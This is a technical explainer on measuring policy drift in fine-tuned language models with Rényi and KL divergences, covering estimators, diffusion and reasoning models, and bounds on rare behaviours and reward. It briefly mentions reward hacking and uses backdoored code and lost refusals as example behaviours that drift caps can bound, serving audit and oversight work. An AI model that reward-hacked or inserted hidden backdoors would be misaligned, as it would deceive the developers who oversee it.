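# Estimating Rényi divergence from samples to measure how far a fine-tuned language model has drifted from its reference

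## Policy drift and the Rényi family of divergences

Policy drift is a measure of how far a round of training has moved the outputs of a language model. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the text that a user reads is one draw from that distribution. Reinforcement learning reshapes the distribution. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The model before this training is the reference policy, π_ref, and the model after it is the fine-tuned policy, π. ("Policy" is the field's word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response.)

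Developers mostly report drift as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, one of a family of divergences that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. Each has an order, α, which sets how heavily the largest changes in probability count. The order affects what the divergence can be used to bound, such as the most that training can have raised a reward. It also affects how hard the divergence is to estimate. A variational formula lets a neural network estimate these divergences from the models' outputs without their probabilities, but high orders need far more outputs than low ones.

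### Why developers limit drift

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used an arrangement that much later work inherited. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of text, started the policy as a copy of a pretrained GPT-2 model, and ran reinforcement learning on a modified reward:

r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β is a number the developer chooses. The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times the KL divergence from the reference, so moving further from the reference lowers the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty for several reasons. A reward model's scores are unreliable for text far from the kind it was trained on. The penalty also keeps some variety in the outputs. In their style tasks, the human labellers judged only style, so the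 penalty was also needed to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, worked out what happens without it. If one response scores highest, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on that response, and this holds even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is the reference reweighted by reward:

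π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. So β works as an exchange rate. At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to its rivals, by 2.7. At β = 0.1 the factor is e^10, or about 22,000.

Many training algorithms also limit the size of each update, but many small updates can still take the model far from the reference. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes this limit, which keeps the optimisation stable, from the penalty for drifting from the reference, which preserves earlier knowledge and curbs reward hacking (raising the score in ways its designers did not intend).

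There is direct evidence linking drift to lost knowledge, but its strength varies. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, some with supervised training and some with reinforcement learning, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic fit to the KL divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variance in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image-classification experiment. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation, with a correlation of 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. A linear fit with that correlation accounts for about 27% of the variance, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. Both papers put the reference policy first in the divergence, the reverse of the order in the training penalty.

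Support for the penalty itself has weakened somewhat. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a flawed reward is still flawed near the reference, so the penalty limits the damage without correcting the reward. If anything, these points make measuring drift more useful, since setting β to zero removes the built-in limit on it. The amount of drift is also hard to predict. Shenfeld and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty, and it still moved the model less than supervised training did.

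A drift figure also depends on which model serves as the reference. It is often the base model, though *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that it need not be. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the best checkpoint so far from the same training run. Sampling settings matter too, because the same weights at a different temperature make a different policy. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 into the reference, which concentrates probability on the more likely words compared with a temperature of 1.

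### The density ratio and the orders

All the divergences in the family are based on the density ratio, w(y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). A ratio of 5 means that training made the response five times as probable. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can get very large. If each of 500 tokens becomes 2% more probable, the response becomes about 20,000 times as probable.

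For an order α above 0 and different from 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α−1)) ln Σ_y π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α)

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat (one bit is 0.693 nats). The sum equals the average of w^(α−1) over responses from the fine-tuned policy, so the largest ratios dominate more as the order α increases. The formula cannot be used directly at orders 0, 1 and ∞, where *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) defines the divergence by taking limits.

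Suppose we distinguish responses only by whether they contain a bulleted list. The reference policy writes no list with probability 0.9 and a list with probability 0.1. After fine-tuning, both have probability 0.5. The density ratio is 0.556 for "no list" and 5 for "list".

| Order | What D_α reduces to | Value (nats) | Share of the sum that comes from "list" | Value with the policies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
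| 0 | −ln of the reference's probability for everything π can produce | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| ½ | −2 ln Σ √(π π_ref) | 0.223 | 25% | 0.223 |
| 1 (KL) | average of ln w under π | 0.511 | 50% | 0.368 |
| 2 | ln(1 + χ²) | 1.022 | 90% | 0.495 |
| ∞ | ln of the largest w | 1.609 | 100% | 0.588 |

The order 0 divergence depends only on which outputs each model can produce. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every text some probability, so D_0 between two such models is zero however much those probabilities differ. Order ½ measures the overlap of the two distributions and is a function of the Hellinger distance. KL divergence averages the log density ratio over responses, weighting each by how often the fine-tuned policy produces it. Order 2 averages the ratio itself before taking the logarithm: 0.5 × 0.556 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.78, and ln 2.78 = 1.022. The χ² in the table is the chi-squared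 divergence, the variance of the density ratio under the reference, here 1.78. Order ∞ depends only on the largest ratio, however rarely the policy produces that output.

High orders can thus react strongly to outputs that carry almost no probability. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats an illustration from earlier work. One token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, a ratio of 100 but a shift of only about 0.1 percentage points. Another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81 and a shift of 19 points. Yet the rare token contributes 0.098 to the χ² sum and the common one only 0.036. The paper is concerned with distance from the policy that generated the training batch, but the same arithmetic applies to drift from a reference policy. This sensitivity is a nuisance for stable training, but it is the reason to use a high order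 when checking whether a rare and harmful output has become a hundred times likelier.

### Properties that later arguments need

D_α is never negative, and at every order above 0 it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Rényi divergence also never falls as the order rises. It stays constant (wherever it is finite) only when the fine-tuned policy is the reference restricted to some set of outputs. For example, if a developer samples from the reference and keeps only the one response in twenty that a filter accepts, every surviving response has a probability ratio of exactly 20, and the divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, at every order. A wide gap between KL and D_2 means that a few ratios are far larger than the rest. The gap can be infinite. Van Erven and Harremoës give the example of the divergence of a double exponential distribution from a normal one, which is finite for KL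 but infinite at every order above 1 because the double exponential has so much more probability far from the centre.

Rényi divergence is symmetric only at order ½. For other orders between 0 and 1, swapping the policies is equivalent to changing the order and rescaling: D_α(π‖π_ref) = (α/(1−α)) D_(1−α)(π_ref‖π). For KL, the direction matters in practice. Suppose a fine-tuned policy keeps half of the reference's probability mass, in the original proportions, and never produces the other half. Then KL(π‖π_ref) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(π_ref‖π) is infinite. Huang and colleagues saw a milder asymmetry when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 100 more steps under penalties of different strengths. Stronger penalties cut KL(π‖π_ref) drastically, while KL(π_ref‖π) fell much more slowly. They interpret this as the model having settled on a narrow set of shortcuts and dropped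 other sound ways of solving problems, a loss the penalty hardly discourages. Because policy drift puts the fine-tuned policy first, it reflects behavior that training has added better than behavior it has removed.

The last property is the data-processing inequality. Processing the outputs, even with a random procedure, cannot increase the divergence. If we replace each response with its length, its reward or a classifier's yes-or-no label, D_α between the resulting distributions is at most D_α between the distributions of full responses. In the list example, if bulleted lists go from 10% to 50% of a model's responses to a prompt, drift over full responses to that prompt is at least 0.511 nats in KL and at least 1.609 nats at order ∞, whatever else has changed.

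### A second normalisation

The neural-network estimator comes from Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2021), *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*. They define the divergence with an extra factor of α in the denominator, so their quantity is R_α = D_α/α, and anyone who uses their formula has to multiply the result by α to get D_α. Their scaling is convenient because swapping the two distributions turns R_α into R_(1−α) with no factor in front.

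The two scales coincide only at order 1, but confusing them is an easy mistake to miss. In the list example, R_2 is 1.022/2 = 0.511, which happens to equal the KL divergence. A reader who took it for D_2 would conclude that orders 1 and 2 agree and that no ratio stands out. R_α also doesn't always grow with the order. It is 0.446 at order ½, 0.511 at orders 1 and 2, and 0.423 at order 3, and it tends to zero as the order increases further.

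### How prompts enter

Everything so far concerned a single prompt, whereas a drift figure for a model has to cover many. The standard construction treats prompt and response together as one outcome. Both policies receive prompts from the same distribution, so the prompt's own probability cancels and the density ratio of the pair is the ratio of the response. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses this joint notation to state alignment as reward maximisation under a KL limit. If D_α(x) is the divergence on prompt x and E_x the average over prompts, the joint divergence is

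D_α = (1/(α−1)) ln E_x exp((α−1) D_α(x))

Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2020) compare this form with its alternatives in *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting*. For KL, this form is a plain average over prompts. For α above 1, the exponential puts most of the weight on the prompts with the most drift, and at order ∞ the result is the maximum over prompts. For α below 1, the weight shifts towards the prompts with the least drift.

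Suppose the fine-tuned policy matches the reference on 99 prompts out of 100. On the remaining prompt, it produces only outputs from a set that has total probability e^−10 (about 1 in 22,000) under the reference, and it keeps their relative proportions. By the same reasoning as for the filter, that prompt has a divergence of 10 nats at every order. The joint divergence is then 0.02 nats at order ½ and 0.10 for KL, which is too low to alarm anyone, but it is 5.40 at order 2 and 10 at order ∞.

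*Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) uses the joint form, but *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) averages D_α(x) over prompts at every order and says that this departs from the standard definition. In the case above, the average is 0.10 at all orders and barely reflects the one bad prompt.

Bleuler and colleagues prove that above order 1, the average can also violate the data-processing inequality when someone discards the prompts and pools the responses. For example, suppose two prompts are equally common and the reference writes lists 10% of the time on both. The fine-tuned policy writes lists 10% of the time on the first prompt and 90% on the second. Lists then make up 50% of its pooled responses, and the pooled D_∞ is 1.609, as before. The separate values are 0 and ln 9 = 2.197, which average 1.099.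 Pooling discards information, so it should not increase the divergence, yet the pooled value is higher than the average. The joint D_∞ is 2.197, which is above the pooled value, as the inequality requires.

With the joint form, the estimate depends on which prompts are chosen, and more strongly at higher orders. In the earlier case, where the model has drifted on only one prompt in a hundred, a random test set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. The estimated divergence would then be zero at every order.

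## Deciding whether to use output probabilities or samples

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right and compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each step. Anyone who can run both policies can therefore score a finished response exactly. One pass through each model gives the log probabilities of the response's tokens, which sum to ln π(y|x) and ln π_ref(y|x), and the difference between these sums is the log density ratio. Estimating from samples alone requires training a critic (a neural network that scores outputs) to approximate that ratio, which introduces additional error. This is worthwhile only when the probabilities are unavailable or describe something other than the output of interest.

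Sampling settings are part of the policy, so token probabilities have to be computed at the same temperature used for sampling. Settings that discard unlikely tokens, such as top-p sampling, can make the probability ratio infinite, because the fine-tuned policy may produce a token that has zero probability under the reference.

### Estimating KL from exact log ratios

The simplest estimator, k1, averages the log density ratios of responses sampled from the fine-tuned policy. It is an unbiased estimator of the KL divergence, but it can be negative in a small sample even though the KL divergence itself is never negative.

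A popular alternative, k3, adds 1/w − 1 to each log ratio. This term averages zero under the fine-tuned policy, as long as that policy can still produce everything the reference can, so adding it doesn't change the expected estimate. It also makes every contribution non-negative. In the earlier example, where the share of responses with lists rises from 10% to 50%, k1 gives −0.588 for a response without a list and 1.609 for one with a list, while k3 gives 0.212 and 0.809. Both pairs average 0.511, but the standard deviation falls from 1.10 with k1 to 0.30 with k3.

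But 1/w becomes enormous for responses that training has made much rarer. A response that is now a million times less probable contributes −13.8 to k1 and almost a million to k3. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the effect on a GPT-2 model of film reviews fine-tuned towards positive sentiment. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The noise in k3 came from negative reviews, which the reference model often generates and the fine-tuned model hardly ever does.

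Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall in k3 to numerical instability. A shortfall can also arise in exact arithmetic if the fine-tuned policy gives zero probability to some of the reference's outputs. For the policy described earlier that keeps half of the reference's probability mass, the true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, but k3 is 0.19 nats on every response, so more samples would not help.

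Their Rao-Blackwellised estimator reduces the noise in k1, which comes partly from the random choice of token at each position. Rao-Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity with its conditional average. Here, that means computing the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adding these up along the response. In the same experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. This cuts the variance by about half, so about half as many responses give the same precision. The estimate is never negative, and the running time is of the same order as for k1.

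Storing a full distribution for every position takes a lot of memory when the vocabulary is large. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) offer a compromise that sums exactly over the k most probable tokens and samples from the rest. This estimator is unbiased for any k.

### A correct value can come with a wrong gradient

Developers mostly compute these estimates to penalise drift during training, where the gradient must also be correct. The KL divergence depends on the model's weights through both the log ratio of each response and which responses the model tends to produce. Directly differentiating a k1 estimate captures only the first dependence, whose contribution to the gradient averages to zero. A k1 term in the training loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. Subtracting k1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient.

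Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the combinations by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Putting k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried. The common choice of k3 in the loss was stable, although its gradient is that of the token-level KL divergence with the policies swapped, and it did worse than k1 in the reward. On science questions outside the training domain, the relative advantage of k1 in the reward averaged 19% for the Qwen model but only 4% for the Llama model.

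Zhang and Ba recommend penalising each token only for its own divergence, rather than using the correct gradient for the whole sequence. That gradient penalises each token for all the divergence that comes after it, which they found did not help with long reasoning traces.

The dispute matters when reading drift off a training log, but not when measuring a finished model, where only the estimate's value is used. A run can log an accurate KL divergence without having penalised it. The reverse also happens with k2, which is half the squared log ratio. Its gradient is correct for single tokens, but its average in the list example is 0.73 nats, while the true KL divergence is 0.511 nats.

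### Only KL splits into next-token terms

The Rao-Blackwellised estimator relies on a special property of KL. The logarithm turns the product of token ratios into a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E [ KL( π(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the text before token t, and E is the average over such prefixes sampled from the fine-tuned policy. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same rule to show that the divergence of a whole sequence is at most the sequence's length times the largest next-token divergence.

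At other orders, the quantity to average is w^(α−1), which is still a product over tokens. When later ratios depend on earlier tokens, the average of this product does not equal the product of the averages.

In the bulleted-list example, suppose the first token determines whether a response contains a list. If it doesn't, the two policies assign the same probabilities to the remaining tokens. If it does, the fine-tuned policy writes only lists from a set that has probability 1/100 under the reference given that it writes a list, with the same relative probabilities as under the reference. At order 2, the first token contributes 1.022 nats. The remaining tokens contribute ln 100 = 4.605 nats after a list token and nothing otherwise, which averages 2.303 under the fine-tuned policy. These contributions add up to 3.32 nats, but the D_2 of the full response is ln(0.5 × 0.556 + 0.5 × 500) = 5.52.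 For KL, the same addition gives 0.511 + 2.303 = 2.81 nats, which equals the KL of the full response.

The order-2 sum is too low because it weights the two beginnings equally, as the fine-tuned policy does, but at order 2 the list accounts for 90% of the total. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, the second step contributes ln(0.1 + 0.9 × 100) = 4.50, and the total is correct. These weights depend on the ratio of everything written so far, so in practice it is easier to compute w for whole responses and average w^(α−1) directly.

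Every ratio in that average is exact, but the average may be a poor estimate because one rare response with a huge ratio can dominate the true value and be missing from the sample. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that χ² over full trajectories is at least the exponential of the sum of the token-level KL terms, minus 1. This lower bound can be loose. In the example, it is 15.7, while χ² is 249.

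### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from masked positions and fills them in over a number of steps, often several at a time and out of order. The same text can arise through many orders, and its probability is the sum over all of them. A text of L tokens has more than L! possible orders, which for ten tokens is already more than 3.6 million. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that partly masked sequences act as hidden variables and that log-likelihoods in such models are generally intractable.

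The usual substitute for the exact log-likelihood is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). To compute it, one hides a random fraction t of the tokens, adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, divides by t, and averages over many random draws. The result is at most the true log-likelihood under random unmasking. But a log density ratio is the difference between two log-likelihoods, and subtracting one ELBO from the other does not give a bound on that difference. The estimate is too low if the bound is looser for the fine-tuned policy and too high if it is looser for the reference.

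*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this gap from a second error. The ELBO describes a model that unmasks positions at random, but in practice decoders typically choose positions by the model's confidence. Even an exact bound would therefore describe a different policy from the one people use.

Papers disagree about how tight the ELBO is. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han et al., 2025) calls it a tight and effective surrogate in practice, while *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff et al., 2026) calls it loose. *DUEL* reports that one model's perplexity on held-out web text was at most 22.98 by the ELBO and 21.86 by an exact calculation for the decoder in use. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token.) This difference may be small enough to ignore when comparing models by perplexity, but it comes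 to 0.05 nats per token, or 25 nats over 500 tokens. Most of this error might cancel between a reference and its fine-tuned copy, but if the two models' errors differ by 5%, the log ratio is still off by 1.25 nats and the density ratio by a factor of 3.5.

High orders suffer most, because they exponentiate the error. Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025) describe this amplification in *wd1* for the policy ratios used in training. Ou and colleagues encountered it with the KL penalty as well. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k3 on ELBO differences stagnated and training with k1 collapsed, while k2 worked well. This result supports k2 as a penalty, but it is weak evidence about whether ELBO differences can measure drift, because k2 does not average to the KL divergence even with exact probabilities.

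A substitute that needs less compute predicts every token from the prompt alone, ignoring the tokens already generated. Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFFPO* that the divergence between these predictions and the model's real step-by-step predictions grew steadily during decoding.

Two better options exist. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound on the log-likelihood to complement the lower one. In principle, the two can bracket the log ratio between two policies. The first policy's lower bound minus the second's upper bound gives a lower limit, and the first's upper bound minus the second's lower bound gives an upper limit. But the training method drops a constant from the upper bound. This doesn't affect the gradients, but a measurement would need the constant restored. The sampled version of the upper bound is also biased, because the logarithm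 is outside the average.

The calculation by Turok and colleagues gives an exact likelihood instead of a bound. If the decoder chooses positions by a fixed rule, such as always filling the most confident position next, then only one order can produce a given text, so the sum over orders has a single term. The calculation replays the generation with the actual tokens in place of sampled ones and adds up their log probabilities. This needs no retraining and takes as much compute as generating the text. The replay has to use the deployed rule, because the same network under a different rule is a different policy. Each model also needs its own replay, since the reference may fill the positions in another order. The two log-likelihoods then give k1, as for any other model. The method does not cover decoders that choose positions at random.

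### Hidden reasoning, tools and closed interfaces

Many autoregressive models generate a long reasoning trace before the answer. The joint probability of the trace and answer is easy to compute, but the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every trace that could have led to it, and there are too many to enumerate. Someone who wants to measure drift only in the answers users see therefore can't compute the exact probabilities they need.

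The density ratio for a full trajectory can be computed even when the model uses tools whose output probabilities are unknown, such as search engines. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* shows that when both policies face the same prompts and the same environment, the tool's probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, leaving only the probabilities of the tokens the model generated. They don't cancel if the search index changed between the two sets of runs, or if one policy had a tool that the other lacked. Because this ratio is for the full trajectory, measuring drift in the final answer alone still requires summing over the hidden steps.

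The last case is a model that outsiders can reach only through an interface. If the interface returns log probabilities for the tokens it generates, and the auditor can run the reference model, the auditor can still use k1. KL divergence is the average of −ln π_ref over the fine-tuned policy's outputs, minus that policy's entropy. If the interface returns only text, the auditor cannot calculate it even with the reference's probabilities, because the text alone does not reveal the entropy. Hidden system prompts, filters and routing between models also become part of the policy, so a sample-only estimate measures the drift of the whole product. An auditor may want that measurement, but cannot use it to attribute the drift to reinforcement learning.

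### The path-level upper bound

When the developer has step probabilities but cares about the output, there is an option between exact scoring and a critic. The output is a function of the full path (the reasoning trace with its answer, or the sequence of denoising steps). So by the data-processing inequality, at every order,

D_α(outputs) ≤ D_α(paths)

Work on diffusion models already uses the KL version of this inequality. *FAIR-Calib* (2026) applies it to a model and its compressed copy, then splits the path divergence into one term per step. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) proves the same inequality for a policy that learns which position to fill next. Scoring every denoising step can take a lot of computation, so *d2* (2025) merges steps and bounds the resulting KL error.

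For KL, the size of the gap is also known. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it for any hidden variable z and output y:

KL(paths) = KL(outputs) + E_y [ KL( π(z|y) ‖ π_ref(z|y) ) ]

The last term is the drift in how the model reaches a given output. The bound is tight if training changes the answers but not the reasoning behind each one. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks often changes the reasoning and leaves the answers alone, which makes the bound loose. Suppose training shifts a 5,000-token trace by an average of 0.01 nats per token, for a path-level KL of 50 nats. If the final answer is one of four options and each has a probability of at least 10% under the reference, no answer can have become more than ten times as probable. The answer distribution has then drifted by at most 2.3 nats at any Rényi order,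 so the bound of 50 nats is valid but too loose to be useful.

Fixed unmasking rules create a worse problem because they can make the path-level divergence infinite even if both models can produce the same text. If the fine-tuned model fills position 7 first where the reference would have filled position 3, the reference gives that path probability zero. The exact replay is the better method in this case.

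Still, the path-level upper bound takes little compute to estimate, and it complements the lower bound from a critic. A path-level divergence safely under the drift limit shows that the model is within the limit, with no need to train a critic. A value above the limit is inconclusive, because the excess may come entirely from the hidden steps. However, the upper bound holds for the true path-level divergence, and an estimate from a finite sample can fall below that true value, especially at high orders.

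The table sets out the choice. "Scores" means log probabilities from both policies for responses that the fine-tuned policy wrote.

| Access available | Method | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Full next-token distributions from both policies | Rao-Blackwellised estimator for KL | Unbiased and never negative |
| Scores for the sampled tokens only | k1 for KL | Unbiased, but noisier and sometimes negative |
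| Scores, with an order other than 1 | Average of w^(α−1) over whole responses | Exact ratios, but the sample may miss the largest |
| Diffusion model with a fixed unmasking rule | Exact replay under each model, then as for scores | Same as for scores |
| Diffusion model with only the ELBO | Difference of two ELBOs | None: the error can go either way |
| Step probabilities for the path, with interest only in the output | Path-level divergence | Upper bound, apart from sampling error |
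| Outputs of both policies and nothing else | Critic in the variational formula | Lower bound, apart from sampling error |

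## Choosing the order: what each one bounds

A drift of 2 nats allows very different changes in behaviour depending on the order. If the KL divergence is 2 nats, a behaviour that appears in one reference response in a million could appear in almost one in five after training, whereas if D_∞ is 2 nats, it could appear in at most about seven in a million. These limits hold for any training algorithm, and similar limits apply to average reward. For now, we assume that we know D_α exactly.

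### Rare behaviours

Let A be a set of responses, such as all those containing code with a hidden backdoor. Write q for the reference's probability of producing a response in A, and p for the fine-tuned policy's. If we replace each response with a yes-or-no label for A, the data-processing inequality gives

(1/(α−1)) ln [ p^α q^(1−α) + (1−p)^α (1−q)^(1−α) ] ≤ D_α

The largest p that satisfies this is an upper bound on how common the behaviour can have become. D_α and q alone can't give a tighter bound, because a policy reaches this one if it multiplies the probability of every response in A by the same factor and scales all the others down evenly.

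For orders above 1 there is a simpler formula, which is slightly weaker. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves it with Hölder's inequality and credits it to earlier work in cryptography. Hölder's inequality splits the sum over A into two factors:

π(A) ≤ ( Σ_A π^α π_ref^(1−α) )^(1/α) × ( Σ_A π_ref )^((α−1)/α)

Extending the first sum to all responses can only make it larger, and the full sum equals e^((α−1)D_α). So

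π(A) ≤ ( e^(D_α) π_ref(A) )^((α−1)/α)

For a behaviour with π_ref(A) = 10⁻⁶ and a divergence of 2 nats, the cap at order 2 is the square root of 7.39 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0027. At order ∞, the exponent is 1 and the cap is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. Hölder's inequality gives no cap at order 1 or below, but the yes-or-no inequality still gives caps of 0.18 for KL (order 1) and 0.87 at order ½.

For KL, p is at most approximately (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q), which here is 0.195. This cap falls only slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. At order ½, the cap tends to 1 − e^(−D_½) as q goes to zero, so it is almost the same for a behaviour that the reference shows once in a trillion responses as for one that it shows once in a million.

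Comparing orders at the same divergence value makes the high orders look better than they are. A policy with a KL divergence of 2 nats usually has a larger D_2 and a much larger D_∞, so holding D_∞ to 2 nats is far stricter than holding KL to 2 nats. Mironov points out that for a given policy, the bound often falls at first as the order rises, then climbs again.

For example, if two normal distributions have the same variance but different means, D_α is α times the KL divergence. If KL is 2 nats, then D_2 is 4, D_3 is 6 and D_∞ is infinite. The cap on the probability of our one-in-a-million behaviour is then 0.18 using KL, 0.0074 at order 2 and 0.0055 at order 3 (using the Hölder formula above order 1). The cap is lowest at order 2.63, where it is 0.0050, and from about order 7 there is no cap. The highest probability any such behaviour can reach in this case is 0.0030, so the best cap is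 36 times lower than the KL cap and less than twice the true maximum.

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive the best order in general. The distribution proportional to π^α π_ref^(1−α) moves further from the reference as α increases, and the best order is the α at which its KL divergence from the reference equals ln(1/q). For the normal distributions above, the best order is √(ln(1/q)/KL), so it is higher for rarer behaviours and smaller drifts. Dupuis and colleagues describe the order-∞ bound as much cruder than the bound at the best order.

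In practice, the order doesn't need to be chosen precisely. Mironov computed caps for a combination of three ways of adding noise to protect private data, and the caps from the best order were nearly identical to those from the best of 13 fixed orders between 1.5 and ∞. An auditor could therefore report the divergence at a handful of orders and let readers use the one that gives the lowest cap for the behaviour they care about.

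None of this helps once the KL divergence exceeds ln(1/q). Dupuis and colleagues show that every order above 1 then gives only the trivial cap of 1, as does KL itself. The threshold is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million behaviour. The GPT-2 model of film reviews described earlier had drifted by only 6.76 nats, but on that figure alone, something the reference writes once in a million reviews could still appear in 54% of them.

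The caps also require an estimate of q, which Mironov counts as a drawback. If three million reference responses contain no example of the behaviour, q is below about 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. Since the caps rise with q, the auditor can use this upper limit in place of the true value. A given divergence permits a larger relative increase for rarer behaviours. In Mironov's example, with 0.1 nats at order 10, an event can become at most 2.2 times as likely if its probability is 0.001, and at most 4.4 times as likely if its probability is 10⁻⁶. Only order ∞ limits the increase to the same factor for every behaviour.

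When the drift is small, the yes-or-no inequality is worth the extra effort because it gives a tighter cap than the Hölder formula. At zero divergence the policies are identical, but the Hölder formula at order 2 allows a behaviour with probability one in a million under the reference to have probability 0.001 under the fine-tuned model. Mironov lists this looseness among the open questions. At order 2 the yes-or-no inequality reduces to p ≤ q + √(q(1−q)χ²). For the same behaviour with D_2 = 0.01 nats, it gives a cap of about 0.0001, a tenth of what the Hölder formula gives.

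The same caps can bound how much of an existing behaviour training has removed, if the reference almost always showed that behaviour. Suppose the reference refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests. Failing to refuse is a rare behaviour with q = 0.001, so if D_2 on those requests is 2 nats, the fine-tuned policy must still refuse at least 91% of them. If the reference shows the behaviour only some of the time, a useful guarantee requires the divergence with the policies swapped.

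### Average reward

A cap on average reward depends on how often the reference produces very high scores. The usual assumption is that its rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution or rarer. Formally, if r̄ is the average reward under the reference, then for every number λ,

ln E_ref exp(λ(r − r̄)) ≤ λ²σ²/2

A normally distributed reward satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation. A reward confined to a range of width b satisfies it with σ = b/2.

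The bound for KL comes from the tilted policy that weights each reference response by e^(λr), which has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned policy from this tilted policy can't be negative. Writing that out gives

λ (E_π r − r̄) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref exp(λ(r − r̄)) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + λ²σ²/2

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2 KL)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives

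E_π r − r̄ ≤ √(2σ² KL(π‖π_ref))

A KL divergence of 2 nats can raise a normally distributed reward by at most two standard deviations, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Mroueh stresses that a better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the rewards of the reference policy. When the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches the limit exactly. When the tails are somewhat heavier, which Mroueh models as sub-gamma, the bound has an extra term c·KL, where c is a scale parameter of the tail. The reward can then rise in proportion to the divergence.

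When the reward only marks an answer right or wrong, the yes-or-no inequality gives a tighter bound. Suppose the reference answers 1% of questions correctly and the KL divergence is 1 nat. The sub-Gaussian bound with σ = ½ allows accuracy to rise by up to 71 percentage points, to about 72%. The yes-or-no inequality, with a correct answer as the rare behaviour A, caps accuracy at 36%.

Mroueh also proves a bound for orders between 0 and 1:

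E_π r − r̄ ≤ √( 2 [ (1−α)σ_π² + ασ_ref² ] D_α / α )

Here the reward has to be sub-Gaussian under both policies, with parameters σ_π and σ_ref. The proof has the same structure as the KL proof, but it starts from the variational formula of Birrell and colleagues, which contains an exponential average under each policy, so it needs a tail assumption for each. The resulting bound can be tighter than the KL bound if the fine-tuned policy's rewards vary little. Mroueh suggests that a training limit at such an order might also restrict the reward more than a KL limit, and cites earlier experiments in which limits on related divergences did so.

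σ_π is the difficult term in an audit because it depends on the rewards of the policy being audited. If that policy occasionally produces a response with an enormous score, σ_π is large, but a modest sample may not reveal this.

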